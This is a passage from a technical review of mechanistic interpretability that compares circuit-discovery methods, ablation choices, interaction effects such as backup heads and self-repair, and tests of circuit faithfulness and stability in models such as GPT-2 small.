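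The method therefore comes close to EAP without computing gradients. It uses only the last token position and leaves out the step that rescales the residual stream, which may explain some of the difference from EAP-IG.

The researchers tested whether the directions affect behaviour by changing the model's activations along them on 100 Mary-and-John sentences. The probability of the correct name fell to 0.014, almost as low as with ordinary patching. The effect on the logits was weaker. The average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was −4.07, compared with −7.34 for patching.

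These results support using answer directions to find important components. They don't establish the full hypothesis that a component belongs to the circuit *if and only if* the isolated answer tokens activate it differently. The method also uses activations from the clean and corrupted prompts, and whole circuits can score well on average even when individual components break the rule.

### Conditions for borrowing graph measures

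Because a transformer has many possible graphs, *A Path Already Walked* sets conditions for using measures from brain research on it. A claim about the network's structure means little until the researcher has specified:

- which components are nodes, which prompts the graph covers, and how its edges get their weights;
- whether positive and negative effects have separate graphs or share one graph of absolute values;
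- whether the measure respects the direction of edges;
- which threshold removes weak edges, and how to treat pairs of nodes with no path between them;
- which randomised graphs serve as a comparison;
- which aspect of the model's behaviour the measure should predict.

The randomised graphs should preserve the original's architecture, density, number of edges per node and order of layers. For example, researchers say that a network has a "small-world" structure if its nodes form tight clusters but short paths still connect distant parts. A common measure is

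σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

where C measures clustering and L is the average path length. A transformer's residual stream makes L short in almost any graph that includes direct edges between layers. Without a suitable comparison, a short average path may therefore reflect only the architecture. *A Path Already Walked* gives a similar warning about dense attention, which can make measures of path efficiency trivial.

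In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) analysed a network with about 1.6 million connections that had learned from images of handwritten digits. The threshold mattered because, without one, every node in one layer had an edge to every node in the next. After removing weak edges, they grouped neurons that responded to similar image patterns and compared the structure of the groups. Groups with more edges tended to have a higher total edge weight in the first layer (r = 0.56) but a lower one in the second (r = −0.71). The main results held at several thresholds, but they concluded that the structure of these groups hardly explained how the network works.

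*A Path Already Walked* also proposes a test relevant to the distance assumption. Signals in a network could follow shortest paths, spread through all available edges, or move in some other way. Researchers could check whether a mixture of these models predicts behaviour better than any one of them. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, but it specifies what would count against each of its proposals. For instance, a measure fails if it predicts the effects of patching no better than a count of components does.

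### Topological explanation

Some philosophers argue that the structure of a network can explain its behaviour without an account of each causal step. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies this idea to AI, using four conditions that the philosopher Daniel Kostić proposed. A topological property F of a system explains an observed property G if:

1. the system has F;
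2. the system, or another one related to it, has G;
3. if F had been different, G would have been different;
4. F answers the question of why G occurs.

Rabiza's simplest example is a classifier that must separate the middle of a line from its two ends. A network with one hidden unit per layer and a smooth, steadily rising activation function can't do this, however many layers it has, because each unit preserves the order of the points. With two units per layer, it can. The number of units explains the failure, whatever the individual weights are.

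Rabiza argues that this kind of explanation has a practical advantage for large networks. Tracing every interaction between billions of parameters may be impossible, but a structural property can apply to many networks that differ in detail. Critics reply that such explanations either depend on an underlying mechanism or do not really explain anything. Rabiza accepts both structural and mechanistic explanations and thinks they answer different questions.

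The third condition is the hardest to meet. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but changing its reading would not change the weather. Rabiza finds that many published studies of network structure likewise report only correlations, and calls them "candidate explanations".

Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the first-layer filters of image classifiers tend to form a loop of edge detectors at different angles. They then manipulated this structure directly by fixing the first layer of some networks to an ideal version of the loop. After training on one set of digit images, these networks did better on a different set than networks with random or learned filters. Rabiza notes that this shows adding the structure can improve performance, but not what happens if a trained network loses it.

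By the same standard, hop distance does not explain influence in the example network. Merging c and d shortens the route through them from three edges to two without changing their effect on y. The studies of reasoning errors and retrieval failures also offer only candidate explanations, because their interventions changed feature activations or attention weights rather than a chosen property of the graph. A stronger test would change only the depth of a graph. Rabiza doubts that such tests are always possible, since changing one structural property usually changes several others.

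## Components that matter only in combination

Scoring edges individually assumes that each edge contributes independently to the output. In the linear example network, this is true of edges on different paths, even when their contributions cancel. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one edge can depend on whether another edge is intact. Even exact scores for individual edges can't represent this dependence.

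### OR and AND with two inputs

Suppose a component receives two signals, both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted input. A researcher can patch by noising, which starts from the clean run and corrupts a signal, or by denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores one.

| Component computes | Clean output | Loss from corrupting one signal | Gain from restoring one signal | Loss from corrupting both |
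|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (ADDER) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The maximum of two signals behaves like a logical OR because one intact signal is enough to produce the full output. Corrupting either signal alone in the clean run changes nothing, while restoring either one in the corrupted run brings back the whole output. The minimum behaves like a logical AND because it needs both signals, so corrupting either one in the clean run removes the output, and restoring only one in the corrupted run changes nothing.

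The separate scores add up to the joint effect only for the sum. Corrupting both edges lowers the output by 1 for OR and for AND, but noising gives each OR edge a score of 0 and each AND edge a score of 1, so the separate scores total 0 for OR and 2 for AND.

Averaging gradients along the path from corrupted to clean can still give opposite mechanisms identical scores. The functions min(a + b, 1) and max(a + b − 1, 0) equal the maximum and minimum of a and b, respectively, when both signals are 0 or 1. Each function has a gradient of 1 on one half of the path and 0 on the other. With many steps, although the scores add up to the correct total, EAP-IG therefore gives every edge 0.5 for both functions.

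The missing quantity is the interaction between the edges:

interaction = effect of patching both − sum of the separate effects

It is 1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for the sum. (Two edges on the same path interact even in a linear network, because patching either one already removes the path's whole contribution.)

For two edges that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues derive an approximate interaction of −Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two signals and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure at the component's clean input. EAP leaves this term out, and EAP-IG divides it among the single edges. The approximation holds only for small changes and a smooth function. Both functions above are linear near the clean input, so Q is zero there and the approximation misses both interactions.

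### Circuits as logic gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat all the edges into a node as an AND, OR or ADDER gate. They argue that circuits are often incomplete, largely because search methods detect OR gates only partially.

For example, ACDC corrupts the first edge of an OR gate, finds no change in the output and deletes the edge. With only the second edge left, corrupting it destroys the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but contains only half of the gate, and which half depends on the search order. Edge Pruning also keeps one edge, depending on the starting values of its masks, while EAP scores both edges at zero. Chen and colleagues confirmed all of this in a one-layer toy transformer. With denoising, the methods found the OR gates but failed on the AND gates in the same ways.

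The smallest faithful circuit therefore needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues use this removal test to measure completeness, because the original test gives unstable results when it samples only a few sets of nodes. However, a circuit can pass the removal test with parts of its AND gates missing, so the test doesn't establish that the circuit contains everything that contributes to the behaviour.

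Their remedy is to search in both directions, by noising and by denoising. In ACDC, for instance, this means adding an edge's effect in the clean run to its effect in the corrupted run, then comparing the total with the threshold. This at most doubles the computation. Running the two searches separately and comparing the resulting circuits also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to: edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two circuits should be about the same size, or the method will mislabel ADDER edges.

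The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on the Mary-and-John task after removing a circuit with 2,000 edges. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the task requires.

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 34% | 26% | 24% |
| EAP | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| Edge Pruning | 24% | 18% | 16% |

Denoising alone accounted for most of the improvement, but its circuits were clearly less faithful. Combining noising and denoising kept faithfulness close to the level of noising alone. It also made the circuits more stable across random seeds, as expected if the search no longer picks an arbitrary half of each OR gate.

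The sorted gates also match the functions that Wang and colleagues had already assigned by hand to the heads in this circuit. The edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed both a head that detects repeated names and a head that attends to the previous token. Because the functions were assigned independently of the gates, the match supports the classification.

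Three gates don't cover every case. Chen and colleagues mention XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Changing either input alone always changes the output, so both directions detect the edges and the method labels them ADDER. Nested gates are harder still. Take max(min(a, b), c), in which a and b work together and c is their backup:

- Corrupting a in the clean run changes nothing, because c is intact.
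- Restoring a in the corrupted run changes nothing, because b is missing.

The same is true of b, so any method that scores edges one at a time in these two runs gives a and b scores of zero in both directions. ACDC can still find them if it happens to delete c first.

### How far the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the gap between noising and denoising in real models by patching every attention head exactly, in both directions, and comparing the two resulting rankings of heads. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted sentences differ in one word. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

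The pattern follows from their mathematics. The gap depends on how much the patch changes the head's output, how much the rest of the signal differs between the two inputs, and how strongly the function after the head curves. If that function is linear between the two inputs, the gap is zero. The gap was zero, to within rounding, for every component in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a method can do well on compiled transformers without being able to handle interactions.

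Noising and denoising miss different heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring the head with the largest denoising effect in a corrupted run recovers 2.58 of the logit difference, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29, which ranks it 12th by noising. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising. No name occurs twice in the corrupted run, so restoring one of these heads gives later heads nothing they can use.

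Interactions also complicate the usual test of faithfulness. Ablating the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness test ablates the outside heads only while the circuit is intact, so it cannot detect this change of sign.

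### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the best-known OR-like mechanism in a language model because they happened to ablate whole groups of heads. Three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, they found that other heads took over much of the copying, and they listed eight of these as backup name movers.

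*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole layers when a model recalled facts. Ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for it. This can't be a result of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because the model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the amount a head's output directly adds to the correct token's logit with the total drop in that logit after ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The repair was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct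 effect.

They identified two causes. The first is that removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling step amplifies everything that remains. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider that figure only a rough guide. The second is erasure. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

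Erasure also contributes to self-repair in the Mary-and-John example. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which suppress the correct name less when the name movers are removed. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can work despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline components, and components in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

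The Mary-and-John task is one example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail completely here. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on these can separate them. Their method therefore measures each head twice:

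score = size of its effect with the name movers removed − size of its effect with them present

Scoring heads with the three name movers removed identified the documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Freezing those eight at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, which is direct evidence that they compensate for the missing heads.

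However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove. The method's scores also correlated only weakly with measured repair across a wider set of mechanisms (average rank correlation 0.12).

The label "backup" may also cover several kinds of head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three heads on Wang and colleagues' list had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. When the name movers were ablated, another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

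### Does a backup switch on?

A linear network can produce the same measurements without a switch that turns on when something fails, which is what the word "backup" suggests. For example, let P = x, N = x − P and y = P + N, with x = 1 on the clean input and every corrupted value equal to 0.

| Ablated | P | N | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

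Ablating either node alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both destroys it, as in an OR gate. Yet ablating P does not change how N works. N's weight on P stays at −1, and the ablation only removes the signal that was holding N at zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in language models is mostly of this kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and measured the contribution of later parts:

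contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. The contribution of a part that switches on after a failure would stay flat and then rise. A part with a constant negative γ, called a counterweight, gives a straight line.

Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

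This is the best current explanation of self-repair, but the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. The two held-out strengths lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves would fit too. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

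Their argument also implies that two studies can measure different amounts of repair in the same component. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another input corresponds to different values of λ, and these values depend on the data.

### Attention as an interaction

Attention heads create interactions because they multiply attention weights by values. The query and key determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. In simplified form, one token contributes w × v, where w is the attention weight and v is the copied signal. If both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, the product acts as an AND gate, so restoring v has no effect while w is still 0.

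The attention score contains another product. If the query is a sum of features q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, then the score is

q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

Each term belongs to a pair of features. Ordinary attribution graphs avoid these products by freezing the attention weights.

Newer methods add attention to the graph. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and multiplied query and key features to find the pairs that contributed most to each attention score. They got a clear graph for induction, but the model was too limited to show much else.

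Neuronpedia has offered such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Lorsa units appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a Lorsa unit shows the individual features and the query–key pairs that contributed most to where it attends. The pairs are listed beside the graph rather than drawn as edges, so a search for paths or connectors would still miss them.

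Another option is to reduce the number of pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of the attribution between features then took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. But these simpler circuits describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Hyperedges and interaction scores

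An ordinary edge joins two nodes, but a hyperedge can join more, so one hyperedge from a and b to y can represent an AND gate directly. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses a related structure, the directed simplicial complex, in which a group of three or more neurons can form a single unit. The connections in a complex record how suppressing some neurons affects others, whether or not a signal passes directly between them. In one small hand-built network, only four of the ten connections in each complex could have appeared in an ordinary circuit. The paper's comparison with circuit methods covers only connections that could appear in a circuit, so it doesn't test whether the larger groups improve on one.

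Hyperedges can describe a joint effect, but a researcher still has to find the group of components that produces it. GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs. Searching over whole attention heads is more manageable because they form only 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Measuring interactions between pairs of components may not be enough to find a mechanism. If three heads are perfect substitutes for each other, corrupting any two changes nothing, so all three pairwise interactions are zero and only the three-way interaction reveals the mechanism. AND gates, by contrast, produce redundant interactions under noising. An AND gate with ten inputs has a nonzero interaction for every group of two or more inputs, 1,013 in all, although one hyperedge would describe it.

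Gong and colleagues' method avoids listing groups. It measures how much a head's effect changes when the name movers are removed. This change equals the sum of the head's interactions with the name movers, of every order. Testing 141 heads this way takes 284 evaluations. The sum doesn't show which name mover a head backs up, and positive and negative interactions within it can cancel.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that accounting for every interaction would require searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. They suggest using the gap between noising and denoising as a warning instead. Measuring the gap takes only one more patch per component, and a large gap marks a component whose score depends on the rest of the network. A small gap is weaker evidence that the score is independent, since a and b in max(min(a, b), c) interact but have no gap.

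Including these mechanisms also makes circuits larger. If an OR gate has ten inputs, a circuit judged only by faithfulness needs just one of the input edges, while a complete circuit needs all ten.

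## Testing whether a circuit is faithful and stable

A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the Mary-and-John task. The same circuit can score well over 100% if a researcher switches off the rest of the network in a different way. The search for a circuit can also return different edges when the prompts or settings change.

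### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every ablation test:

1. how fine the nodes are, from whole layers to single features;
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
3. which value to put in: zero, an average, a corrupted value or noise;
4. whether to ablate every token position or only some;
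5. whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
6. whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. It then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. The original test had ablated nodes at specific token positions by replacing their activations with averages.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
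|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use corrupted values instead of averages | Lower (statistically significant only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The first result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so the edge test matches their hypothesis best.

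The last change can alter the score considerably. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

In the example network, the faithfulness score depends on the replacement value. With everything else at its corrupted value of zero, the circuit x→a→y has an output of 2, which is 65% of the full 3.1. If half the inputs in a dataset are 1 and half are 0, the averages of a, b, c and d are all 0.5. Ablating with averages adds −1 through b, 1.5 through d and 0.05 through the direct edge, which raises the output to 2.55, or 82%. The benchmark's faithfulness formula subtracts the empty circuit's output from both the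 circuit's output and the full network's output, which brings the score back to 65%, although this correction is exact only in a linear network.

How faithful a circuit appears also depends on the output measure. If y is a logit difference, the five-edge circuit's output of 5 overshoots the full network's by 61%. But both give the same answer, so the circuit would look perfect if measured by accuracy, and the probability of the right option out of the two rises only from 96% to 99%.

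Ablating with zeros and ablating with corrupted values can even define different tasks. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so corrupting the edge changes nothing, while setting it to zero makes the output wrong. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with corrupted values, which explains their poor results on these small models. When the same kind of ablation was used to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three search methods tested recovered it perfectly.

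Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges when a circuit is defined by edges, and ablating at specific token positions when the circuit specifies them. The replacement value they recommend depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zeros are suitable for explaining how the model predicts that a name comes next, and averages for explaining which name it predicts.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that replacing a component's activation can do. Deletion removes information that the network needs, and only this damage measures what the component contributed. Spoofing adds misleading information, such as a name that isn't in the sentence, and later components may respond to it in ways that never occurred in training.

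To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with one constant, the same for every prompt:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component's output is a

The loss measures how far the predictions are from the full network's when a constant replaces the component's output. Gradient descent finds the constant that minimizes this loss, starting from the component's average output. No other replacement that ignores the current prompt can give a lower loss. Zero and the average are themselves constants, and the loss from randomly drawn values is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

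On the Mary-and-John task, the median component in GPT-2 small had an optimal-ablation loss that was 11% of its loss with zeros, 33% of its loss with averages, and 18% of its loss with values from another random sentence. Most of the damage under those three methods therefore came from spoofing. Matched corrupted inputs came much closer to optimal ablation, at 89%, and ranked the components in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91).

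The method is useful when no matched corrupted input exists, as with many open-ended behaviours. However, the constants are tuned to the task, so a fair test needs prompts that were not used for tuning.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the idea of an ideal circuit into three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024):

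- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to do better than the other. The tests allowed a deviation of 0.1 from a probability of one half.
- **Independence:** after ablation of the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt is statistically unrelated to how well the full network does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing most irrelevant edges. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

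They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and largely behaved as an ideal circuit should. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Model | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | small transformer | independence, minimality |
| Python documentation | small transformer | minimality |
| Mary-and-John | GPT-2 small | none |
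| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | none |

None of the four circuits passed the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges in GPT-2's greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in its Mary-and-John circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

These standards are demanding, but a circuit can pass the tests without meeting them. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, not by how much, so a circuit that does much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no significant difference or dependence. A test with too few prompts may miss one, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

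Testing many parts separately can instead make unimportant ones look important. At a significance level of 5%, about 1,600 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges would pass by chance even if none were important. In their minimality test, Shi and colleagues correct for the number of edges. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, calls for similar corrections when researchers screen thousands of neurons. It also finds no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

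### Why a random circuit is a necessary baseline

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random circuit of the same size would score. The example network is small enough to check every set of edges. Only one of the 56 sets of three edges, the chain x→c→d→y, comes within 0.2 of the full output, compared with eight of the 56 sets of five edges. Coming within 0.2 is therefore much weaker evidence for a five-edge circuit than for a three-edge one.

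The random circuits must also be able to carry a signal. In 43 of the 56 three-edge sets, no path through a, b, c or d is complete, so the output is at most 0.1 and almost any proposed circuit would outperform these sets. Shi and colleagues avoid this by adding complete random paths from input to output until the random circuit is large enough.

By this standard, the published circuits did well, including those that failed all three strict tests. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

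Tests of necessity were less clear. Ablating each published circuit did more damage than ablating a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the network, but the difference was not always significant when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network. For the two GPT-2 tasks, ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the ablation used corrupted values, but not when it used zeros. Components outside a circuit can push towards the wrong answer once the circuit is gone, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found, so a larger drop in performance doesn't always mean a better circuit.

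### New data and new wording

A circuit that passes these tests may still depend on the particular prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by repeating searches on altered datasets and calculating the Jaccard index of the resulting circuits:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The experiments used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

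| Change to the data | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.44 |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling old prompts does more harm than writing new ones, but a resampled dataset is effectively smaller because it contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with many repeats. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing tests left out subject–verb agreement.

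Some of the variation comes from the model. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average, so the gradient approximation adds further noise.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reduces that noise with a new scoring method, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a signal, as if the signal changed equally at every step. CEAP uses the actual change at each step:

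score = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in the signal during that step)

Suppose the gradient is 10 in the first of two steps and 1 in the second, but the signal changes by 1 only in the second step. EAP-IG gives a score of 5.5, while CEAP gives the correct score of 1. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits were similarly faithful to EAP-IG's and overlapped at least as much across samples.

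Even with better scoring, the circuit found still depends on how the prompt is worded. The same paper found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, but they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

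In practice, an intervention may fail on new wording. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs when the researchers patched it into another. They doubt that a complete circuit for a whole task is attainable, since a task can have countless templates.

Some variation between prompts is less worrying. For one sentence, the circuit's relative error was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Such extreme values usually come from dividing by a tiny difference. Wu and Barez developed their query-circuit measure to avoid this problem, and reporting the gap in outputs without dividing also avoids it.

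### Search settings and transcoder checkpoints

Two searches on the same data can also return different circuits. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the greater-than task with two combinations of settings. One summed the scores and used mean values for ablation, and the other took the median of the scores and used corrupted values. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only about three. Their circuit errors were nearly identical, at 0.19 and 0.20.

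Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above their own average of 0.561.

Attribution graphs also vary because their features depend on how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. About 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when each transcoder had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when each had a million.

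The features that recur mostly correspond to single neurons of the original network. In the smaller transcoders, 94% of these neuron features had a match, compared with about 9% of other features. In the last third of a model's layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, the share was at most a third. A graph from a second transcoder may therefore resemble the first near the output but look quite different near the input.

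### Consensus subgraphs

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the edges on which several searches agree. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = number of graphs that contain edge e / total number of graphs

The consensus subgraph contains every edge whose score meets a chosen cutoff. A cutoff of 1 keeps only edges that appear in all the graphs. Parekh pruned one attribution graph with three pairs of thresholds and measured how much of the original influence on the output remained.

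| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Node threshold 0.6, edge threshold 0.95 | 625 | 78% |
| 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 88% |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 93% |
| In all three | 625 | 78% |
| In at least one | 25,478 | 93% |

The paper's main result is that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, but each graph in this run contained the one before it, so the consensus is the smallest graph. A grid of 25 threshold pairs was more informative. Its consensus had 180 edges and kept 72% of the influence.

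Agreement between graphs also doesn't guarantee completeness. If two edges feed an OR gate, a search may keep one on some runs and the other on the rest. The consensus then contains neither, although the mechanism needs at least one. In Parekh's three-threshold run, 6,214 edges outside the consensus carried 45% of the total influence of the edges present. These edges are worth reporting separately, since some may belong to real alternative routes.

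Combining graphs from different transcoders would be a stronger test than changing the thresholds, but it would require first matching features across the transcoders. Parekh leaves this to future work.

### Soft circuits

Another option is to avoid the cutoff altogether. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a soft circuit as a list with one number for every edge:

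c(e) = average loss with e ablated − average loss of the full network

Two soft circuits are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order. Sun measures this with a rank correlation and calls the circuits equivalent if the correlation is at least some threshold α. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between the circuits for randomly chosen subtasks is high for each of the considered ways of dividing the task.

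Sun tested this on addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand. At α = 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number belonged to a different family from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy also differed between some of these mirrored subtasks, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

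That makes soft circuits a promising way to detect where a model lacks a general method. Sun also prompted two larger models to reason step by step about sports questions, which raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. The prompting may have improved each separately, so the result doesn't show that greater stability raised the accuracy. In the addition test, the number of families depended strongly on α, with only one family at 0.4 and a separate family for every subtask as α approached 1. A rank correlation over more than 79,000 edges gives the order of thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of the few that matter.

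### What counts as the same circuit

A July 2026 study by Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, shows how easily a comparison can mislead. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some were ordinary dense models, and in others training held most of the weights at zero. From each model they extracted three kinds of circuit:

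- a core circuit, the compact set of components that preserves the right answer;
- a support graph, which also includes the components that read, route and write the information;
- a pruning graph, the smallest tested set of top-ranked components that keeps the loss below a fixed limit.

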